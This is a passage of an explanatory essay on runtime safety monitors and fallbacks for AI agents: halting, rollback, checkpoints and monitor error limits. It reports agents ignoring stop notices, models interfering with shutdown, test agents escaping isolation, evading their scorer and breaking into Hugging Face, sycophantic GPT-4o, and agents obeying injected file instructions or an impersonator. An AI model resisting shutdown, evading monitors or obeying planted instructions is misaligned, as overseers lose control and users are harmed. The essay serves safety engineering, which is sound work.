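The computation also needs a list of every possible outcome of every action. Including outcomes that never happen only makes the filter stricter, but the guarantee fails if the list omits one that can happen. The logs alone are not enough to compile this list. Baheri and Wei also tested a filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact. It assigned zero probability to hazards that did not appear in the logs and certified the system as free of risk. An adversarial agent then caused harm in every trial.

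*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which computes such filters for learning systems, counts any situation that its model of the environment rules out as a win for the system. This is a reasonable design rule, because a controller only has to work in the environment it was designed for. But if the real environment does something the model rules out, the guarantee no longer covers what happens next.

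These outcomes include other people's actions. The table assumes that no customer places an order during the restore. If the restore takes an hour and the shop stays open, it can overwrite a new order, so restoring is not safe from any state in the table. The script would have to close the shop first. A colleague with the right password could also delete both databases and the backup, and if the model includes that action, no state is recoverable under any fallback. The designer therefore has to exclude some human actions, and the guarantee no longer holds once somebody takes one of them.

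Tools that run code make the outcomes even harder to list. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. An algorithm can decide this when memory and running time are limited, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves large cases in a practical amount of time.

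Runtime assurance is still possible under these proofs, because the monitor does not have to predict what the agent will do and may refuse any program it cannot analyse. Franco and Gershenson rule out only a filter that blocks every dangerous program and no harmless ones. Their warning about lists of approved tools matters more in practice. If a list includes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), the agent can pass it dangerous code as data. An engineer who models the call "run this script" must therefore count everything the script has permission to do as a possible outcome.

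### Defining failure

Franco and Gershenson assume a given set of dangerous programs rather than define danger, which they call partly subjective because a program that harms Bob and spares Alice may look safe to Alice. The elimination computation also starts from a given failure set, and its result depends heavily on that set. For example, without the three-day limit on processing orders, halting would be safe in every row of the table.

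If the failure set omits some harm, the computation still produces a valid proof, but the proof does not cover that harm. The shop's failure set does not include privacy breaches, so a new database that anyone on the internet can read passes just as a locked one would. If the set were so broad that any customer complaint counted as failure, no state would be recoverable, and the monitor would never let the agent start.

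Baheri and Wei also assume that halting is always safe because it hands control to a human. A filter that allows only halting therefore has a certified risk of zero in every task, though they call it "safe and useless". For the shop, the assumption is false in three rows of the table unless the human who takes over deals with the affected orders within three days.

### States that look the same

Even a correct region is useful only if the monitor can tell which state the system is in. When it can't, the computation has to run over sets of states instead of single states. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) describes how to do this with sets that each contain all the states consistent with the observations so far. Ten states can form 1,023 nonempty sets, and thirty can form more than a billion.

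A monitor may also lack the evidence it needs, and then no amount of computing helps. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for any monitor that decides whether to allow an action. The paper is a draft, but the proof is short and uses only standard probability. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let α be the chance that the monitor allows it in the unsafe state, β the chance that it refuses it in the safe state, and δ a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much the monitor's evidence differs between the two. Then

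α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Suppose the monitor receives only the agent's tool calls. Before step 5 it has received the same four calls whether or not twelve orders are stranded, so δ = 0. Because the evidence is the same in both states, the monitor must allow the deletion equally often in both. If it allows the harmful deletion at most 1% of the time, it must therefore refuse the harmless one at least 99% of the time. Even if the evidence usually differs, with δ = 0.9, the two error rates must add up to at least 10%.

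Better evidence can overcome this limit, but a cleverer decision rule cannot. A monitor that compares the orders in the two databases can distinguish the states almost perfectly. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) applies the same idea to files. Before an agent changes a file, the system checks that an independent, byte-for-byte copy of the original exists, rather than relying on the agent having called a backup tool. No query can establish some other facts, such as whether a colleague plans to use the old database next week but has told nobody.

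Wan and colleagues describe three ways to operate safely without telling the states apart. Engineers can design the system so that the unsafe state never occurs, for instance by closing the shop between steps 2 and 3. The monitor can restrict the agent to actions that are safe in both states, such as leaving the old database in place. Or the monitor can transfer control to the fallback.

The last of these works only if the fallback is safe in both states. Restoring a backup does not meet that condition if the monitor cannot detect whether new orders have arrived since the backup. Choosing correctly between two fallbacks that are safe from different states also requires the monitor to distinguish those states. Cruise's software made such a choice when it pulled over instead of staying still.

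### How small errors add up

Monitors often test each proposed action separately, and each test has some chance of passing an unsafe action. Suppose this chance is 5%, errors are independent, and the agent proposes only unsafe actions, trying another whenever the monitor blocks one. The chance that an unsafe action gets through within ten proposals is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Within fifty proposals, it is about 92%.

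The chance of at least one error over ten proposals ranges from 5%, if the tests always err together, to 50% in the worst case, if no two ever err on the same occasion. Wan and colleagues stress that none of this requires a malicious agent. Language-model agents routinely retry, because the program that runs the loop usually returns a refusal as an error message and the model then proposes something else.

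They solve this by working out the whole set of permitted actions from the state and limiting the chance that this set contains any unsafe action, so the number of attempts makes no difference. Baheri and Wei's filter already works this way. It looks up which types of call the current state allows, so an agent that repeats a forbidden call is refused again.

Wan and colleagues also give a limit for a whole task. The chance of a violation is at most the sum of the risks at each step, plus the risk that the fallback's certificate is wrong. The certificate is the design-time argument that the fallback keeps the system safe from the states in its region. For 200 steps with a risk of 0.1% each and a 1% risk of a wrong certificate, the limit is

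200 × 0.1% + 1% = 21%.

This is an upper limit. If the step errors were independent, they would contribute about 18% instead of 20%. Reducing the total to 2% with the same certificate would require lowering the risk at each step to 0.005%. Long tasks therefore need a far more reliable monitor than short ones.

The limit holds for any agent that cannot bypass the monitor, even one trying to defeat it. It also assumes that a single monitor checks all actions. A company that checks an agent's emails in one program and its database commands in another would need a new analysis.

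For a general-purpose agent, the 1% is the weakest part of this calculation. Wan and colleagues assume the certificate is given and don't say how to obtain it. For a car, engineers can derive one from the physics of braking and test it on a track. For an agent that may be given any task, there is no computed region to certify, so there is no basis for using 1% or any other figure.

### Narrower problems

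The computation becomes practical again when the state is a quantity that software can measure, such as money spent. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 budget rents servers at $5 an hour each, and the fallback needs up to two hours to shut them all down. With n servers running and m dollars already spent, the fallback stays within the budget only if m + 10n ≤ 1,000. An agent with 10 servers can spend up to $900 before the fallback must act, but one with 40 can spend only $600, because more servers cost more while they are being shut down, just as a faster car needs more distance to stop.

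For quantities that behave in more complicated ways, *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) divides the range of possible values into a grid of cells and runs the elimination on the cells. One cell counts as leading to another if any point in the first can lead to the second, so the approximation is conservative.

Such a region protects only the quantities used to define it. For example, an agent can stay within its budget while sending false notices to customers. Adding more quantities helps, but designers should not combine them into a single score, because an improvement in one could then hide a dangerous change in another. *SiLR* (2026), a paper on agents that run infrastructure such as power grids, proves that no single number can safely replace comparing states quantity by quantity. Its software runs each proposed action in a simulator and applies the action only if it passes that comparison.

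A simulator or sandbox (a closed copy of the environment) lets an agent make mistakes without consequences, but only the mistakes that the copy can reproduce. If the migration agent rehearses on a copy of the shop's data, no customer places an order during the rehearsal, so no order is stranded, step 5 deletes nothing of value, and the plan passes. To expose the flaw, engineers would have to simulate customers placing orders, and anyone who thought to do that would probably have found the flaw already.

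Restricting the agent to one kind of task goes further, and it worked well in Baheri and Wei's experiment. They built a simulated file system in which the agent had to get confirmation and then change production files. In 39 of each agent's 150 episodes, an instruction hidden in a file told it to delete the production logs and email them out. Six of the seven agents used small open-weight language models, and the seventh followed a script. Without the filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the agent, but with it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe.

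On average, the filter forbade only about four of the 96 combinations of state and action. The largest model completed the task in 55.3% of episodes with or without it. A smaller model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because, after the filter refused an action, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, at its most predictable setting, always halted without completing the task.

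Although the models were far weaker than current ones, the guarantee depends on the setting, not the model. Baheri and Wei designed that setting and described it with four yes/no facts and six types of call. They state that the guarantee holds only while the environment, tools, permissions, chosen facts and definition of harm stay the same. A company that moves databases the same way every week could meet these conditions. But if it gives the same agent a tax return the next day, its engineers have to choose new facts, collect new logs and define harm again.

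## Halting the agent

A company that cannot compute a recoverable region for every new task needs a fallback that works from almost any state. Stopping the agent seems to be one. A stop is simple to build because engineers don't need to know what tasks the agent will get. An operator can use it at any time, and once the agent has stopped, nothing depends on the agent's competence. If all of this holds, halting is the natural fallback for open-ended work.

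### What each kind of halt leaves running

People use the word "halting" for at least five different interventions.

| Intervention | What stops | What may keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one action | One tool call | The agent, which usually proposes another call |
| Pausing with state saved | The loop that runs the model | Jobs the agent has started elsewhere, other agents working for it, and its access to accounts |
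| Ending the process | The loop, with the loss of anything nobody saved | The same jobs, agents and access |
| Revoking credentials | New logins with those credentials | The agent itself, sessions that are already open, and anything with other credentials |
| Withdrawing the model from service | Every agent that depends on the model | Jobs already started, and programs that can switch to another model |

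Suppose the migration agent schedules the deletion of the old database for midnight, and an operator ends the agent's process at eleven. The scheduler is a separate program, so it still deletes the database at midnight. If the operator revokes the agent's credentials instead, the deletion fails if the scheduled job uses them, but so does any script that needs them to copy the twelve stranded orders across.

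Agents can also pass work to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that interrupting such a group requires a reliable record of every sub-process its members have started or delegated. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The companion report leaves to future work how to retire an agent safely, which includes revoking its credentials and ending its sub-agents and background tasks.

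Withdrawing a model affects the most agents at once. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case from 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to a news report that Perez cites. An agent partway through a task on either model would have stopped at whatever step it had reached, for a reason unrelated to the task. Anthropic restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July.

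### The sequenced shutdown

Perez, a law professor, distinguishes four kinds of stop. The simplest is the red button on an escalator, which anyone can press and which seldom makes matters worse. A process plant needs a sequenced shutdown, in which operators carry out steps in a set order. A railway needs a networked stop, because halting one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. The fourth kind is for AI agents, whose activity is spread across models, tools, cloud services and users. The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of such a system, but none can stop all of it, and the agent may work around the stop.

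Chemical plants show why halting is not always simple. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment may cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Trained operators therefore follow a written procedure to shut the plant down, and an automatic system of sensors and valves shuts it down if a measurement crosses a threshold. Machinery standards also distinguish a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before removing power.

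Engineers can also design a plant so that a loss of power or signal drives it towards its safe state. Stopping the plant is then simple for the operator, but only because the engineers have already worked out what the safe state is and how to reach it. Nobody has done that work for an agent that has just received a new task.

Step 3 of the migration, directing new orders to the new database, becomes a sequencing problem if it takes more than one tool call. Suppose the shop takes orders through a website and a phone app, each with its own setting for which database it writes to. Step 3 then takes two calls, and if the agent halts between them, website orders go to the new database and app orders to the old one. If the staff have started working in the new database, a halt just after step 3 strands twelve orders and no more. A halt between the two calls also strands every later app order. At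 40 app orders a day, another 120 are waiting by the time the first of them passes the three-day limit.

Making the second call would end the split, and so would undoing the first and copying back the website orders that had arrived in the meantime. A program that only ends the agent's process can do neither. Engineers could remove the problem by having the website and the app read the same setting, so that one call switches both. Otherwise, they could group the calls that belong together and allow a halt only between groups. This requires knowing which calls belong together, and in an unfamiliar task perhaps only the agent knows.

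An order to stop can specify steps to complete first. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". According to Perez, passenger alarms on current British trains work similarly. Pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform so that people can get out.

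Some halts stay safe only while something else keeps working. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed the railway's instructions and shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, and the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it has stopped. An agent's halt can fail in the same way. If the agent had been deleting old log files from the shop's server every night, the disk will eventually fill up after it stops, and the database will then refuse new orders.

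### Asking an agent to stop

An operator can send the agent a message telling it to stop, or have the program that runs the agent's loop stop executing its tool calls. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested both methods.

In the main test of messages, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes and then write a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. In 20 runs, Munirathinam added the notice to the output of the agent's command, where a server could put it. In another 20, the same text arrived as a message in the conversation. In a control group of 20 runs, the agent received no notice and always finished the job.

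None of the 40 agents that received the halt notice stopped. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, which was roughly the rest of the job. The channel affected only whether they noticed it. All 20 agents that received the notice in the conversation mentioned it, but none did when it was in the command output. Those 20 tended to finish the work first and report the halt afterwards.

The result depends on the model. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. An operator who relies on messages would therefore have to test each model separately and retest it after every update.

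The second method used an interceptor, a program that scans every tool result for the halt notice and ends the loop when it finds one. On a simulated task with six models, it stopped all 120 runs that contained a notice and none of the 60 that did not. Without the interceptor, agents that received the notice stopped in 28 of 120 runs. Munirathinam acknowledges that the perfect score follows from the design, because the model gets no further turn once the notice arrives.

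This was a small pilot by one author, mostly on models that are now old, and the server check took only about four commands. Munirathinam also concedes that an agent that runs two more harmless commands and then reports the halt may have been winding down rather than ignoring it. For choosing a fallback, a bigger limitation is that the agents in the server check only read data, so every stopping point was equally safe. In specifying the notice, Munirathinam says that an agent should complete "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". The experiment could not show whether agents can identify that step.

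The split migration contradicts the claim that halting needs no competence, because someone has to recognise that making one more call, or reversing the last one, will leave the shop in a better state. An agent may have the knowledge to do this but may not comply. An interceptor reliably stops the loop but has no information about the task.

Operators can combine the two methods, much like a category 1 stop. They ask the agent to reach a safe point, permit only a few calls for that purpose, and end the loop when a time limit expires. This may improve the typical outcome. But if the agent ignores the request, the halt is still abrupt, so anyone arguing that the combination is safe has to show that an abrupt halt is safe too.

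Too much compliance is also a risk. Perez cites a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights because a stranger told it to. The stranger had impersonated the owner simply by changing his display name. Anyone who controls the server can write a stop notice into a command's output, so an agent may sometimes be right to ignore one.

In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with the mechanisms meant to shut them down. But a model acts only through the program around it. Perez points out that operators can stop that program by conventional means, such as closing an account or cutting a connection. This works only if the agent does not have permission to change those controls.

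### How often anyone stops a harmful system

People may fail to use a stop button even when one is available. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

Perez studied how often AI systems are stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez excluded 187 of 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 99 were orders from courts or government bodies, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product, and only 32 were technical cutoffs inside the system.

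Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident under rules that Perez had fixed in advance. They agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements by a set procedure. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification in five. Both models can therefore make the same mistake, though the rate in these difficult cases does not apply to the whole set.

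The 80% figure is not a failure rate for stop buttons, because stops that prevent harm rarely reach a database of harms. Perez also did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. For example, when a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping centre, the centre withdrew its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop.

The findings on why nobody stopped the system are more directly relevant to fallbacks. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have used an available stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop could have existed but did not. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked legal or institutional authority, partly because the study's rules treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. But for autonomous systems, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots, so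 the study contains very little evidence about agents that do office work.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a better example for such agents. OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of some 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to Perez, they found a way to communicate, reached the open internet and tried to evade the program that scored them. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and ended it, but could not tell who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

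Hugging Face could shut the intruders out of its own systems, but it could not end their processes on OpenAI's side and did not know whom to ask. OpenAI controlled the test and could technically have halted the agents at any point, but it did not yet know that they were responsible for the intrusion. An organisation that always wants to be able to halt its agents has to arrange in advance who can stop each part of the system and how those people will learn that they should.

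### What the rules require

Perez also surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and company frameworks. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. Only three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The proportion depends partly on Perez's choices. For example, Perez counts thirteen US state chatbot laws separately, and counting them as one would make it seven out of 28.

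The most specific provision, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The developer must build in this capability. Perez criticises the Act for leaving open who may order a halt and on what evidence.

The Act is right to require a "safe state", but it applies the requirement to the AI system. An agent could stop cleanly, with its files closed and its log complete, while the shop's orders were going to two databases. It is unclear whether that would satisfy Article 14(4)(e). A useful reading of the article would have to cover whatever the AI system was controlling, as the engineering definition does. The article also covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and an agent that moves a shop's database may well not be one.

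Bengio and colleagues go further than the Act. In the companion report, interruptibility means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the execution environment, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

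This correctly treats the halt as only part of the job. But whoever controls an agent's environment often doesn't control the places its actions affect. OpenAI ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the damage was on Hugging Face's systems. The shop can restore its own database but cannot remove an email from a customer's inbox. Reverting can also do harm, as when restoring the backup erases twelve orders, so "when necessary" leaves the operator with a difficult decision.

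### When halting is safe

Halting an agent is safe if the world stays out of the failure set until someone deals with what the agent left behind. The operator must know that no scheduled job or other agent will continue the harmful part of the task. The agent's last group of calls must be complete, and whatever keeps the situation stable must last until someone can step in. An agent that only reads files or writes drafts meets these conditions at almost every step, but one that runs a live service may never meet them.

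A monitor can apply the Simplex rule by allowing a tool call only if halting right after it would be safe. During the migration, it would block the first of the two calls in step 3, and the agent would have to find a way to switch the website and the app together. It would also block the agent from scheduling the midnight deletion while the old database held the only copy of an order.

This rule makes some ordinary tasks impossible. Suppose an agent has to close the shop for ten minutes to upgrade the database software. If the agent halts during those ten minutes, the shop stays closed until someone reopens it. If the company counts a long closure as a failure, it can permit the upgrade only if it has another fallback, such as an engineer standing by. Halting is a sufficient fallback for many tasks, but a monitor with no other fallback must refuse every task that passes through an unsafe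 state.

### What a later resumption needs

A language model retains nothing from one turn to the next except what the program feeds back to it. If the program saves the conversation and the agent's files, another copy of the model or a different model can continue the task. This would have let users of Fable 5 continue with another model while Fable 5 was unavailable.

The conversation may not show what has happened, though. Suppose step 4 sends an email to 5,000 customers, and a halt interrupts it after 2,000. The saved conversation contains the request to send the emails but no result. If the agent repeats the request, 2,000 customers get the message twice, and if it skips the request, 3,000 never get it. To continue correctly, the agent needs the mail service's record of which messages went out. It also needs a list of the jobs and sub-agents it had started, and new credentials if someone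 revoked the old ones. Finally, it must check for changes since the halt, such as new orders.

The reason for a halt also affects how operation should resume. Tomašev and colleagues call for safe resumption procedures in case an interruption proves unwarranted. In the agent markets they propose, full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Similarly, when the 737 MAX was grounded, the regulator set no date for its return and required specified corrections to each aircraft before it flew again.

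Fable 5's withdrawal also ended with a fix. The government had justified its order by citing a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards. According to Perez, Fable 5 returned worldwide after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked this method. Such a fix addresses whether a model can run safely again, but a company whose agent has stopped halfway through a migration also has to find out what the agent had done.

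The saved conversation may contain the cause of the problem. If the agent halted because it had followed an instruction that an attacker hid in a file, the conversation still contains that instruction, and an agent that resumes from it may follow the instruction again. An operator can discard the conversation and keep only the records of the database and the mail service. This removes the planted instruction but also the agent's plan, so somebody has to work out from the records what remains to be done.

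## Reverting to an earlier version

An operator who does not trust a halted agent to continue can revert to an earlier state. Engineers call this "rollback", but they use the term for three different operations. The first replaces the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its responses, with those of an earlier model. The second restores a checkpoint, which returns the agent's conversation, and sometimes its files, to a saved point but keeps the same model. The third undoes the agent's changes to databases, accounts and other people's affairs, where that is possible.

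Suppose the migration agent has just redirected new orders and left twelve stranded in the old database. The operator could bring in an earlier model, which would read the same conversation, or restore a checkpoint from before step 3, which would leave the agent with no record of redirecting orders. Either operation changes only the controller, so the twelve orders would remain stranded.

### An earlier model as the baseline controller

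Simplex began as a way to install new software while keeping the old version ready to take over, so an earlier model looks like a natural fallback. An earlier model has a record in use, which Sha accepts as an alternative to a formal proof. A policy built specially as a fallback would lack that record at first. The earlier model can usually work with the same instructions and tools. The developer already has its weights, so it does not have to build anything.

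OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reverted to an earlier version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after an update made it too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and by Sunday had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable.

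The rollback protected users from the new behaviour with little disruption. They lost any improvements from the update, which combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, but they could still use ChatGPT throughout. However, the earlier model was not available immediately, and the new prompt was the quick remedy. A day's delay matters more for agents, because one that migrates databases could finish many migrations in that time. A company can shorten the delay by keeping the old version running alongside the new one, if it is willing to pay for both.

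### What a record in use can support

OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so the earlier version had not passed one. The update's other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The case for the earlier version therefore relied on how it had behaved in ordinary use. That record was enough for this fault, but such a record is weaker evidence than it may seem.

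If a model has completed n independent tasks without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean tasks rule out rates above 0.3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. The tasks also have to resemble those the fallback will face, and in this respect agents differ from aircraft. The Boeing 777's normal controller should keep the aircraft where the older controller can fly it. An older model's record consists mostly of tasks that it started itself, whereas a fallback takes over in the middle of a task that another model may have mishandled. Engineers could measure the failure rate after such a takeover by running the new version up to a random step and handing the task to the old one, though the result would hold only for the kind of task tested.

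Old and new versions may also share faults. Suppose the new version fails on 2% of tasks and the old version on 4%. If their failures are independent, the old version can handle 96% of the tasks the new one fails on. If the old version fails on every task that the new one does, it can handle none of them, even though its overall failure rate is still 4%. Some overlap is likely. According to OpenAI, each major update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, which shapes the answers of a model already trained on a large body of data. Faults from that earlier training could persist through every update.

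Even sycophancy was probably present in the previous version in a milder form, since OpenAI believes the update weakened a reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, adds that the company was still testing fixes after the rollback.

The older version also has to work with what the newer one leaves behind. A chatbot leaves little beyond a conversation, but agents that work for months accumulate much more state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists task ledgers, permissions, credentials and commitments to outsiders alongside ordinary memories. If the newer version wrongly noted that the manager had approved the email to customers, the older version will treat the note as fact. An operator who erases the notes loses the correct ones too. After classifying 435 works on such agents, Ding and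 colleagues concluded that researchers have concentrated more on storing and retrieving this state than on restoring it.

Finally, the older version may lack the skill to finish the task. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao et al., 2026) tested two generations of Qwen models on the same three sets of agent tasks. With no recovery method, Qwen3-14B completed 39% of tasks on average and the newer Qwen3.8-27B completed 72%. The newer model is also larger, so the gap does not reflect age alone. Companies often deploy a new version because the old one could not do the job, and in those cases reverting means giving up the task. Reverting may also be dangerous, since a less skilled model that takes over a half-finished migration can make the damage worse.

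### Diverting requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 had a built-in fallback when it was released on 9 June 2026. According to Perez, it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that diverted requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. In Simplex terms, the classifiers were the monitor and the weaker model was the fallback. Unlike the GPT-4o rollback, the switch applied to individual requests, so users kept the full model for everything else.

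The fallback was there to prevent misuse. According to Perez, an attacker could have used the full model's hacking skills or its knowledge of biology and chemistry to do serious harm. The weaker model was safer because it could do less, but that also made it less helpful to legitimate users, such as a drug developer whose question the classifiers diverted to it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, but defenders outside that group had only the weaker model for such work.

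A weaker model gives an attacker less help, but its lack of skill does not protect against accidents. If a shop's migration has gone wrong, for example, a weaker model is more likely to lose the shop's orders. A developer who calls a weaker model the safer fallback therefore needs to say whether it is meant to prevent misuse or accidents.

The case also shows how much a fallback depends on its monitor, because a request that gets past the classifiers reaches the full model, however safe the weaker one is. Anthropic objected to the government's order of 12 June, arguing that the demonstrated way around the safeguards was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Whoever was right about the danger, the flaw was in the monitor, which Anthropic repaired by adding a classifier before Fable 5 returned.

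### What a checkpoint restores

Restoring a checkpoint keeps the same model but changes its context. This makes sense when the fault lies in the conversation, such as a planted instruction or an early misunderstanding. It doesn't help if the model would repeat the mistake from that checkpoint.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve systems that save and restore agents. It finds three kinds of checkpoint, which differ in how much they cover.

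| What the checkpoint covers | Examples | What returns to the saved point | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent program's own records | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, results so far, pending steps | Files, running programs, outside services |
| The project folder | Hermes, Cline | Project files, and some or all of the conversation | Running programs, files elsewhere, outside services |
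| The whole virtual machine | E2B | All files and running programs inside it | Outside services, and any records kept outside the machine |

Restoration works in four steps:

1. While the agent works, the program saves checkpoints. LangGraph does so after each step of a workflow, and Cline after each file change or command.
2. After a fault, an operator or the program chooses a checkpoint.
3. The program loads the saved parts. Everything else inside the agent system either keeps its present state or restarts from some other point, and the outside world stays as it is.
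4. The program runs the model on the restored conversation, and the model chooses its next action afresh.

The third step can pair a restored conversation with data that has changed since the checkpoint. Suppose the migration agent compares the two databases after step 2, finds that they match and saves a checkpoint. It then crashes, and the operator restores it two hours later. The restored conversation still contains the finding that the databases match, but twelve orders have arrived in the meantime. If the agent relies on that outdated finding and redirects new orders, it leaves those twelve behind in the old database. This can happen even when the checkpoint is intact and the software has restored it correctly.

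Wu and colleagues measured how often such mismatches arise. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 runs in all, then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and repeated the work that had followed it. The checkpoint left out something that mattered to the task in 67% of runs and combined parts from different moments in 28%. In 11%, something outside had changed since the checkpoint, and in 68%, the model's second result differed in a relevant way. They counted a difference as relevant if it could make the task fail or change its outcome, so these figures measure how often restoration creates a hazard, not how often it does damage.

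Whole-machine checkpoints eliminated the first two problems. Even so, the model's second attempt differed in about half of those runs.

### Doing the same thing twice

The most serious problem with restoring an agent is that it may repeat an action whose effects remain. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. The program saves a checkpoint, and the agent makes the payment. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The program restores the checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent pays again and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

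To prevent accidental repeat payments, banks require a unique reference on each request and pay only once if the same reference arrives twice. This works for an ordinary program that saves the reference and resends it. In the example, the model generates the reference after the checkpoint and generates a different one after the restore, so the second request looks like a new payment to the bank. Setting the model to always choose the most likely next word does not reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

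Zheng and colleagues tested the example with Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without a checkpoint. The test was small and they designed it to trigger the fault, so it shows that the fault is real but not how common it is. They also surveyed twelve agent frameworks and found user reports of related faults, such as repeated emails and charges, in all twelve. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

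A restored agent can also regain permission that it has already used. In a second test, an agent used a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After a restore, it had the approval again and could use it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the server checked only that it was genuine, but the server rejected them when it kept its own list of used approvals.

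Developers can't assume that their framework handles this. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without repeating completed work, but in the tests it repeated completed steps that had outside effects. LangGraph did not repeat recorded work after an ordinary pause, but it did after the operating system killed the process. LlamaIndex Workflows warns developers that earlier work may run again and that they should make it safe to repeat.

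Changing the order of acting and recording does not solve the problem. If the agent pays first and crashes before the program records it, the restored agent pays again. If the program records the payment first and the agent crashes before paying, the restored agent never pays. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and forced a failure between the act and the record. Acting first went wrong in 90 of them and recording first in 93. Forgotten outside effects appeared in only 2.3% of their 1,735 benchmark runs, but mainly because few of those tasks used outside services, so the low rate is little evidence that agents that pay invoices are safe.

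*ACRFence* proposes placing a separate program between the agent and its tools to log every irreversible call. The log is kept outside the checkpoint, so a restore does not erase it. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the program returns the earlier result without acting again. If the call differs, for example by naming another recipient, the program blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the task. If the call would reuse an approval that has already been used, the program warns the agent before the call is made.

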